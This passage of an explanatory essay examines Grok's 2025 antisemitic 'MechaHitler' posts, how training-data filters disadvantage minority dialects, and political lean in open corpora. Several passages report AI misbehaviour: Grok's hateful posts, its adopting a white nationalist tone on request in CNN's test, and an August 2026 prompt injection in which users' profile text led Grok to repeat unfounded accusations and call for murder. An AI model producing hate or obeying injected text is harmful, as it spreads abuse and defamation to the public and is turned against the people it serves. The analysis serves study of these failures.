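Many observers blamed the published line instead. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the behaviour apparently stemmed from the weekend's edits. Those edits reportedly also removed advice to be cautious about posts on X and web search results.

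There is good evidence that edits like these affect Grok's politics. The New York Times ran Grok with old system prompts and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July. A version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral, with answers similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

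This is a good behavioural test of published instructions, and people who read the prompts could tell roughly which way the answers would move. It does not show that the "politically incorrect" line made Grok praise Hitler. The line had been in place since the weekend, before the upstream update and the worst posts. xAI evidently did not consider it the main cause, because it brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July. The company had changed other parts of the system by then, so Grok's later behaviour on X cannot show how much the line contributed on 8 July.

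Several researchers doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts. Solomon Messing of New York University, interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, thought a change in pretraining or post-training was more likely. Messing said that developers would normally prevent hateful replies through post-training, and compared relying on one system prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly started using its next model, Grok 4. "Fixing this is probably going to require retraining the model," Ringer said in a report carried by Value the Markets. In *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025), on the website of the university's Siebel School, Ringer said that editing the instructions might make Grok's behaviour "a little bit better".

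These researchers were commenting before xAI published its explanation, and they had no access to Grok's training. A gradual increase in hateful training text would not explain an overnight change, as the Engadget article acknowledges. A new set of weights could explain it, but xAI denied that the model was involved, and outsiders could not inspect the weights or the training data.

Still, the researchers had a strong point about what an instruction can do. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, that a model can discuss conspiracy theories only if it has trained on them. Riedl also thought a few added words could push a model past a tipping point. In the notation used earlier, a reply y has the probability

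p_θ(y | s, c),

where θ is the weights, s is the instructions and c is the conversation. An update to the prompt changes s, and this can act as a trigger. The weights determine how much the probability of a hateful reply rises when s changes. A model whose probability rises steeply after a mild instruction has a disposition towards such replies, even if they almost never appear under its usual prompt.

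Goedecke, a software blogger, writes that pretraining gives a model the ability to write as a huge variety of characters, post-training selects a subset of them, and the system prompt narrows that subset to the single character the user meets. On this view, the old instructions could have led to antisemitic posts without containing antisemitism themselves, by selecting a character whose replies included it from a range that post-training had left too wide.

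Almost every large model trained on web text has learned what praise of Hitler looks like, so the ability to produce it would not set Grok apart. How easily a model produces it matters more. xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model is reasonable if it means that the weights did not change on 7 July, but the weights could still have contributed to the result. Musk seemed to concede this on 12 July, in posts reproduced by Maginative (2025). He wrote that he had spent hours trying to make the system prompt avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and he hoped the next foundation model would fix the problem.

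### Separating trigger from disposition

An experiment could distinguish these explanations fairly well. The testers would collect the threads in which Grok was tagged on 8 July, including any posts and search results that the application code had added. They would run the same Grok weights on each thread several times, with and without the old instructions, and then run other companies' models on the same inputs. If h(θ, s) is the share of hateful replies from weights θ under instructions s, the effect of the old instructions on a model is

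Δ(θ) = h(θ, s_old) − h(θ, s_without).

A large Δ for Grok would confirm that the instructions were a trigger. Comparing it with Δ for the other models would show whether Grok was unusually susceptible to them.

| Result for Grok | Result for other models | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only with the old instructions | Equally hateful with them | The instructions are enough to affect models generally |
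| Hateful only with the old instructions | Rarely or never hateful | The instructions triggered a disposition particular to Grok |
| Hateful with or without them | Rarely or never hateful | Grok's weights, or something else in its input |

The testers should also run the "politically incorrect" line both by itself and with the old instructions, because the combination may have a much larger effect than either does separately. They would need many runs. If one reply in 1,000 is hateful, a test of 200 replies has an 82% chance of finding none, and testers would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An ordinary check before release would miss offensive posts this rare, but a bot that answers a large public can still produce many of them.

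xAI's ablations correspond to the comparison within Grok. CNN tried something closer to the comparison between models, as Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* describes. Its correspondent Hadas Gold asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok 4 whether people should be careful around Jews, and all three gave straightforward answers without hatred. Gold then told each to adopt "an edgy, white nationalist tone" and repeated the question. Gemini and ChatGPT refused, but Grok called Jews "the ultimate string-pullers". CNN repeated the test over several days, and by the Sunday Grok no longer responded in the same way.

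The result supports the view that Grok needed less prompting than its competitors. But it is limited evidence about 8 July, because Gold used Grok 4 and explicitly requested white nationalism, whereas the old instructions called only for frankness and a matching tone. Each product also has its own hidden instructions and safety checks, so the refusals may not come entirely from the models' weights. A fairer test would give the models identical system prompts and no additional safeguards.

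### Whether the correction held

Grok returned to X within days and rejected users' calls to bring back "MechaHitler". But Grok 4, which xAI had launched on 9 July, soon began giving "MechaHitler" as its surname. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and retrieved jokes about the incident. The old instructions were gone, but Grok could still retrieve text that resulted from them. Willison (2025) documents xAI's remedy, which was to instruct Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity. The company later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

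The same model often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the war in Gaza. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), nothing in the system prompt told it to, and the prompt asked for sources representing all sides. Willison suggested that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that his opinions were relevant. Reading the instructions would not have revealed this behavior, and they contained no faulty line to remove. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis and commented in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

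Tests of later versions suggest that weaknesses remained. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how well six models detected antisemitism and other extremism. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) reports that Grok came last. According to Tom's Guide, it did particularly poorly in longer conversations and with images and documents. Recognising hateful material is a different skill from not producing it, but the poor results in longer conversations are relevant because Grok joins other people's threads.

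Other incidents are harder to connect with the correction. The non-consensual sexual images studied in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) are a different kind of failure. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Grok criticised Musk in November 2026 for associating with a Nazi on X, but a single reply is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

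A case from August 2026 is closer to the fault of July 2025. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that users wrote provocative statements into their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them. Grok made unfounded claims that Musk had committed sexual crimes and called for his murder. Asked to explain, it described the incident as a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence by itself, but this one matches the reported method. xAI had said in 2025 that its old code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts already on X, and that it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse. A year later, users could still get their own words into Grok's replies through text that the application code supplied to the model.

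## Word lists and classifiers that decide which text a model learns from

A filter can be as short and readable as the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, but correcting the filter does not change a model that has already finished training.

Developers filter training text partly to make models less offensive, and the bias that auditors have found in these filters is mostly a side effect. Filters aimed at pornography and hate speech also remove harmless text by and about minorities, so the model has less of it to learn from.

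### From web page to training text

Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from its April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the main filtering steps. A program deletes lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in punctuation, which removes most menus and buttons. It discards pages that have fewer than five sentences, contain "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or get less than a 0.99 probability of being English from a language detector. It also discards any page with even one word from the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

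The snapshot had 1.1 billion English pages. Without the word list, 395 million would remain, and with it 365 million do. The list therefore removes about 8% of the pages that pass the other filters, but 21% of the words, because the pages it removes are on average more than three times as long as those it keeps. One would expect this from the rule. If each word on a page has a small chance p of being on the list, the rule removes a page of n words with probability

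1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in 10,000, that is about 4% for a page of 400 words and 33% for a page of 4,000.

Newer pipelines have more stages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the filters of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Rules about blocked websites, length and repetition come first, then a language filter, then a classifier that scores each page's quality. Of pages with comment sections, 28.8% pass the rules, 40.4% of those pass the language filter, and 47.1% of those remaining pass the quality filter, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Small differences between groups also compound. If one group's pages were a tenth less likely than another's to pass each of three stages, 27% fewer of them would remain.

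Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It then gives new text a score between 0 and 1, and the filter discards text that scores above a threshold the developers choose. Unlike a word list, or blocklist, a classifier can catch an insult made up of ordinary words and can let a medical page mention sex. But it is harder to audit. An auditor can read a word list in a few minutes, whereas the classifier's rule is in learned weights, which are hard to interpret, as a language model's are, though on a smaller scale. The classifier can also pick up biases from its training data. If "gay" appears more often in the toxic comments than in the harmless ones, the classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

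### The 2021 audit of C4

C4's word list originally kept a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed. Wrongly blocking a word there does very little harm, since the user can finish typing it, but the same mistake in a corpus filter removes a whole page.

The list includes "sex", so a reader can guess that it will remove some pages about health, but learning how many requires examining the removed text. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

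They also searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(term and removal) / (P(term) · P(removal))]

The measure is zero if the list removes pages with the term as often as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation had higher values than terms for race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. The list therefore often removed such pages correctly, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

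Dodge and colleagues used a classifier based on 60 million tweets and US census data to assign each page to a dialect of English. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

These percentages depend on a dialect classifier that works poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to that dialect. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, so some of the 42% may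 not have been ordinary writing. The direction of the result still seems right, because a separate program that looked for grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found all of them less often after the word list was applied.

Deleting the word list would do little to make up the shortage. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American English makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4 and would make up 0.11% without the list. The sources of the text matter more. Half of a sample of C4 pages came from servers in the United States, and for every 100 of those, only about three came from servers in India. A server's location is a rough guide to where the writer lives, however.

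Dodge and colleagues also looked for a connection between the corpus and a model's behaviour. They gave 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to UnifiedQA, which was built on a model trained on C4. One question was which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. UnifiedQA tended to associate Jewish people with positive answers and Arab people with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

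The match is suggestive, but the researchers chose this pair after seeing the model's answers, so it is not a prediction. They also acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. Showing one would require training a second model on altered text, which they did not do for this comparison or for the counts of removed pages. The audit shows how the word list changes the corpus, but its advice against using blocklists depends on a reasonable guess about how those changes affect models.

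### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters on 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl: the C4 word list, a list of slurs from the HateBase project, the toxicity classifier of the original Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tests three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a finished model's inputs and outputs and block those they label unsafe.

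The researchers picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Of these, 72,659 were flagged by at least one filter, and the table shows the share of those 72,659 that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
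| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The percentages in the table cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the word list deletes three-quarters of all web text about transgender people, and the percentages can't establish which group loses more text overall. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 1,000 about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, the word list would remove 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people.

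The table shows that the filters disagree. The slur list flags mentions of transgender people less often because it has no slurs aimed at them. An auditor could have predicted this by reading the list. The two classifiers show almost no gap. We therefore learn little about one developer's filter by auditing another's.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of named people in five samples of Common Crawl before and after filtering. The C4 word list removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. The shares were lower for people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, at 1.6% for men and 3% for women. The slur list and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Part of the gender gap comes from text that the filters were supposed to remove, since the occupation they removed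 most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

In the 2026 audit, two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences, considering the possible harm of keeping each one and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One sentence they would have kept compares a drag queen in a story to the activist Sylvia Rivera. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how doctors examine warts.

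This is good evidence that filters make many mistakes, but 88.5% is not the error rate of a typical filter, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are presumably harder cases. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.46. A larger and more varied group might well have removed more sentences, or at least different ones.

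Filters also let hostile text through. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge classified 2,948, or about 1%, as toxic or demeaning. But the annotators disagreed with most of the guardrails' classifications too, so it is unclear how many of the 2,948 are really hostile. A newer classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), trained on labelled web pages rather than comments, still has trouble with context. Most of the pages it wrongly flags report on harm.

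### Quality filters and African American English

Quality filters, which are meant to remove spam and bad writing, can remove far more text than toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one that favours pages resembling Wikipedia and another that favours pages resembling those Reddit users link to. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of sentences and the Reddit filter removed 45%.

Neither the Reddit filter nor the Wikipedia filter is a substitute for a toxicity filter. The Reddit filter removed only 31% of the sentences that word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful, compared with 45% of all sentences, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the corpus afterwards. The Wikipedia filter also raised their share. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters based on such sources also tend to favour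 text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Deas and colleagues examined how 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality treat African American English. They compared each filter's average scores on two equal-sized sets of web texts, one that the dialect classifier assigned with high confidence to African American English and one that it assigned with high confidence to the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave African American English lower scores, which makes its removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which most people would probably not have expected from the filters' descriptions.

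The comparison uses average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would remove at the threshold a developer sets. It also relies on the dialect classifier at high probabilities, where the annotators had found it least reliable. In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared how the filters treat tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of real conversations in the dialect. Most filters rated the conversations highest, but there are few such transcripts on the web.

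Across 12 open corpora, the share of documents in African American English ranged from 0.18% (about one in 550) in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, to 0.0009% (about one in 110,000) in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The two corpora also differ in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to filtering.

More text in the dialect would not necessarily improve a model. The annotators judged that about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating it on social media. They also thought that 24.5% of the texts left after the word list was applied reinforced stereotypes. The share was higher before filtering, so the list partly worked, but it missed spellings such as "fuk". The exact percentage is unreliable because the annotators hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical.

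### How much outsiders can read

Audits like these depend on developers publishing their filters, and most do not. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for removing harmful text into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked websites and human review. One type is only a statement that the developers followed their own safety policy. They found no mention of any such method in the reports on several other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. C4 is unusual because outsiders can obtain it both with and without the word list applied.

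Recent reports can still be vague about filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that automated filters removed sexual content and some personal data from the pretraining corpus, but its section on safety filtering names no word list, classifier or threshold. An auditor could not test those filters on sentences about transgender people or text in African American English, and would have to guess the filters' effects from the model's answers.

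### Training with and without the filtered text

The best argument for filtering is that it makes models less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored the pages of C4 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and made three smaller versions of the corpus by removing pages that scored above progressively lower thresholds. The strictest version kept 22% of the pages. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on each version and had it continue thousands of harmless prompts, 25 times each. The model trained on ordinary C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the prompts, compared with 17% for the model trained on the strictest version. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

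Because only the corpus changed, this is good causal evidence that toxic pages contribute to toxic output. However, the filtering also made the models worse at predicting text in general, and the loss rose most on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for a range of detoxifying methods. The concern behind the corpus audits is therefore justified, at least for strict filters. Developers may not need strict filters to reduce toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues left C4 as it was and used a classifier to choose among up to four candidate continuations, the figure fell from 44% to 5%.

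Post-training also makes the effects of filtering harder to judge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with a billion weights on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a web forum notorious for abuse. 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each corpus, and the amount of C4 stayed constant. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of their two tests.

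| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference judgements | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the network's activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the pretrained model more toxic, but after every treatment that model was less toxic than one trained without the text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more abuse represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. The effect was generally weaker once the share of 4chan went much beyond 10%, and it may not carry over to far larger models. Still, an auditor who had 4chan posts removed from a corpus could have left the finished chatbot more toxic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from other experiments, that filtering can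 durably keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well against toxicity.

Few experiments have tested whether filtering out toxic text also reduces social bias, which is a separate problem. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tests this with small models trained on about 100 million words. The researchers used classifiers to find toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.4% of the corpus, and trained one model with these sentences and another without them. Removing them significantly reduced the model's preference for stereotypical sentences but made it slightly worse at language.

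That slight loss of ability could have explained the result, because weaker models usually show less bias of this kind. The researchers therefore trained a third model after dropping the same number of harmless sentences. It lost about as much ability, but its bias fell less, which is good evidence that the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the stereotypes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what an auditor would want to know. However, the models are tiny, fill in missing words rather than write answers, and had no post-training, the stage at which Li and colleagues saw the effect of toxic text reverse.

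The bias tests also do not cover dialect. A filter could reduce a model's stereotypes while making the model worse at understanding African American English, and a developer who ran only the stereotype tests would count the filter as a success.

Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it might avoid this trade-off. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They combined rewritten pages with a better classifier, examples of refusals and warning tags in the training text. Together, these cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, but that rate does not measure social bias. When the BabyLM researchers had a large language model rewrite their toxic sentences, bias fell only a little. They suspect that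 the rewritten sentences brought in biases from the model that wrote them.

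## Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents in open training corpora

Toxicity filters leave most political argument in a corpus, because a polite case for lower taxes or higher pensions contains nothing a word list would catch. To find out whether the remaining text leans left or right, an auditor has to sample documents, label them and count the labels. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and compared the counts with how models trained on the same text answered political questions.

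The study uses three models with published training corpora that do not overlap. Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, was trained first on Dolma 3 and then on the smaller and more selective Dolmino 3. Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on The Pile. Only Olmo 3 also has published post-training data.

### Sampling and labelling

Dolma 3 takes up 4.05 terabytes, so the researchers drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the corpus. The program keeps the first N documents. After that, it keeps document number i with probability N/i, and each document it keeps replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample. Every document in a corpus of M documents therefore has the same chance, N/M, of ending up in the sample.

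The researchers sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other corpora. They left out code, mathematics and non-English documents. Samples this large measure common kinds of text very precisely, but they can miss a small set of documents altogether.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document takes, and what it leaves out. If only one model chose neutral, the document received the other model's label. If one chose left and the other right, the document received Gemma's label.

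| Corpus | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
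| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every sample, but both are rare. Between 94% and 98% of each sample is neutral, a category that includes centrist writing as well as recipes and football reports. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights, renewable energy or affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss markets, Christianity or gun laws.

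The left-right imbalance in the post-training data may partly reflect examples that teach models to be polite. Ceron and colleagues counted 1,466 example answers for the older Olmo 2 that supported a "liberal society", which they define by civil rights, minority protections and gender equality, and 43 that opposed it. No other issue came close to that total. Frequent words in the political part of Olmo 3's post-training data include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", so an answer that declines to generalise about women or immigrants probably often counts as left-leaning.

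### Scoring documents and models on eight issues

A lean to the left or right is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so the researchers also classified each document's stance on eight policy issues, using GPT-5.4-mini. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of a corpus on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 to 1. These are the counts for RefinedWeb:

| Issue | Support | Oppose | Stance |
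|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

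For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. A model's stance on policy p is the average, over the statements that bear on p, of

a · r,

where r is the model's average response, from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement, and a is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it. Language models often change their answers when a question is reworded. Each statement therefore appeared in six versions, including a negated and an inverted one, under 12 different instructions. With 30 answers to each combination, every model answered every statement 2,160 times.

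The models' policy stances mostly matched those in their training corpora. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the two was r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

### What the correlation covers

That average comes from seven model-dataset pairs. Five involve versions of Olmo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb is 0.88. The correlation between Pythia and The Pile is only 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation may be zero. If each of the three model families counted once, the average would be about 0.82.

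Pythia's politics would be hard to predict from its training corpus, the Pile. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining corpora, yet Pythia is the only model that leans slightly towards restricting migration. However, Pythia gave many invalid answers, as models without post-training tend to, so its stance is hard to measure.

Eight issues are very few for a correlation, and their wording makes a high value easy to get. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. A model or corpus that generally leans left will therefore score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, and any two that do will correlate strongly. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb stances in the table, slightly higher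 than that of Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

The correlation therefore shows little more than that the corpora and the models both lean left. A stricter test would score every issue in the same political direction and check whether a model leans furthest on the issues where its corpus does. Ceron and colleagues point to one such match, on law and order, which has the weakest stance in both the data and the models overall. In RefinedWeb, however, the stance on migration is weaker still.

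### Errors when most documents are neutral

The classifier's mistakes matter more than the size of the samples. On 2,923 American news articles labelled by people, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from the training data, it found 81% and 89%, respectively. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning text both times, which suggests that the true imbalance is larger than the table shows.

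False positives complicate this. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. If a classifier has recall r (the share of real cases it finds) and false-positive rate f (the share of other items it wrongly marks), and the true share of cases is θ, then the measured share is

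rθ + f(1 − θ).

When θ is small, the second term can dominate. At θ = 0.1% and f = 0.1%, about half of the documents the classifier flags are flagged wrongly. In the Dolma 3 sample, if the classifier wrongly marked 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, about 4,500 of the 18,196 documents counted as left would be errors.

Nobody knows whether the classifier marks more or less than 1% of neutral training documents as political. The test set drawn from training documents had 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents but no neutral ones. The news test included neutral articles, and the classifier marked 14% of them as political. The rate must be lower on Dolma 3, because 14% of the neutral documents there would be more than twice the total it marked as left or right. Ordinary web pages are presumably easier to recognise as neutral than news, but the researchers did not measure how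 much easier.

Solving the formula for θ gives a standard correction, which *AuAu* (2026) applies to counts of authoritarian answers from language models:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

Applied separately to left and right in the Dolma 3 sample, with the recall from the news test, it gives these results under different assumptions about f:

| False-positive rate, left | False-positive rate, right | Corrected left | Corrected right | Left per right |
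|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| 2.5% | 0% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.8 |

False positives split equally between left and right make the imbalance look smaller than it is, because they add the same number to the larger count and the smaller one. Only a strong tendency to mistake neutral text for left-wing text could reverse the result. That seems unlikely but not absurd, since the classifiers are themselves language models and may have political leanings. The confidence interval reported for Dolma 3, from 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for sampling error.

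The stance scores are somewhat better protected, because the researchers expected the second classifier to discard some documents that the first had wrongly marked as political. But even an accurate total is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a language model correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, but only because its errors cancelled out. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the harmless ones as hateful.

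Ceron and colleagues tried to confirm the imbalance without a classifier by counting documents from 94 popular American news sites. About 85% of those in Dolma 3 came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites (79%) counted as left-leaning, because a site qualified if it had published more left-wing than right-wing articles, even if most of its articles were neutral. Their description is also inconsistent about whether the check covers all documents or only those the classifier had already marked as political. The check supports the direction of the imbalance but provides little evidence of its size.

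### Similar corpora and shared causes

The four pretraining corpora have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. The researchers take this as a sign that curation changes the politics of web text only a little. The similarity also makes their main finding harder to interpret. Falcon2 trained on RefinedWeb, which correlates at 0.997 with The Pile. Its answers must therefore correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with The Pile, on which it did not train, so its match with its own corpus is not distinctive.

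If every corpus and every model leans the same way, the cause may be the data or something else the models share. For chatbots, the obvious candidate is post-training by companies with similar rules and staff. But Falcon2 and the pretrained version of Olmo 3 lean left without post-training, which is a good reason to think that pretraining text contributes. The researchers say that their correlations do not establish causation. However, in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), further training on political text from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, made a model more likely to adopt the views of right-wing users, whereas matched text from Wikipedia did not.

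In an earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific match. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases and used keywords to find documents about each case in five corpora. The models' answers correlated strongly with the stances of the documents but not with those of Americans surveyed about the same cases. If the models simply leaned left, one would expect their answers to match those of Democratic voters too, so this is better evidence that the text itself matters. But only two of the models had trained on exactly the corpus in question, and Llama 3 70B, which scored the documents, is from the same family as two of the tested models and may share their leanings.

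Asking pretrained models for opinions works poorly, because they often continue the text instead of answering. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) instead measures how well models predict what parties write. It uses perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits and is lower when the model predicts the text better. The paper ranks five party families in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. Post-training hardly changed the pattern, which again suggests that it comes from pretraining.

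But conservatives came second for every model except one, where they narrowly came first, and parties to the left of the social democrats did worse. This looks more like a bias toward established parties than toward the left. Perplexity also measures familiarity rather than agreement. A model might predict a manifesto easily because newspapers have quoted similar ones for decades.

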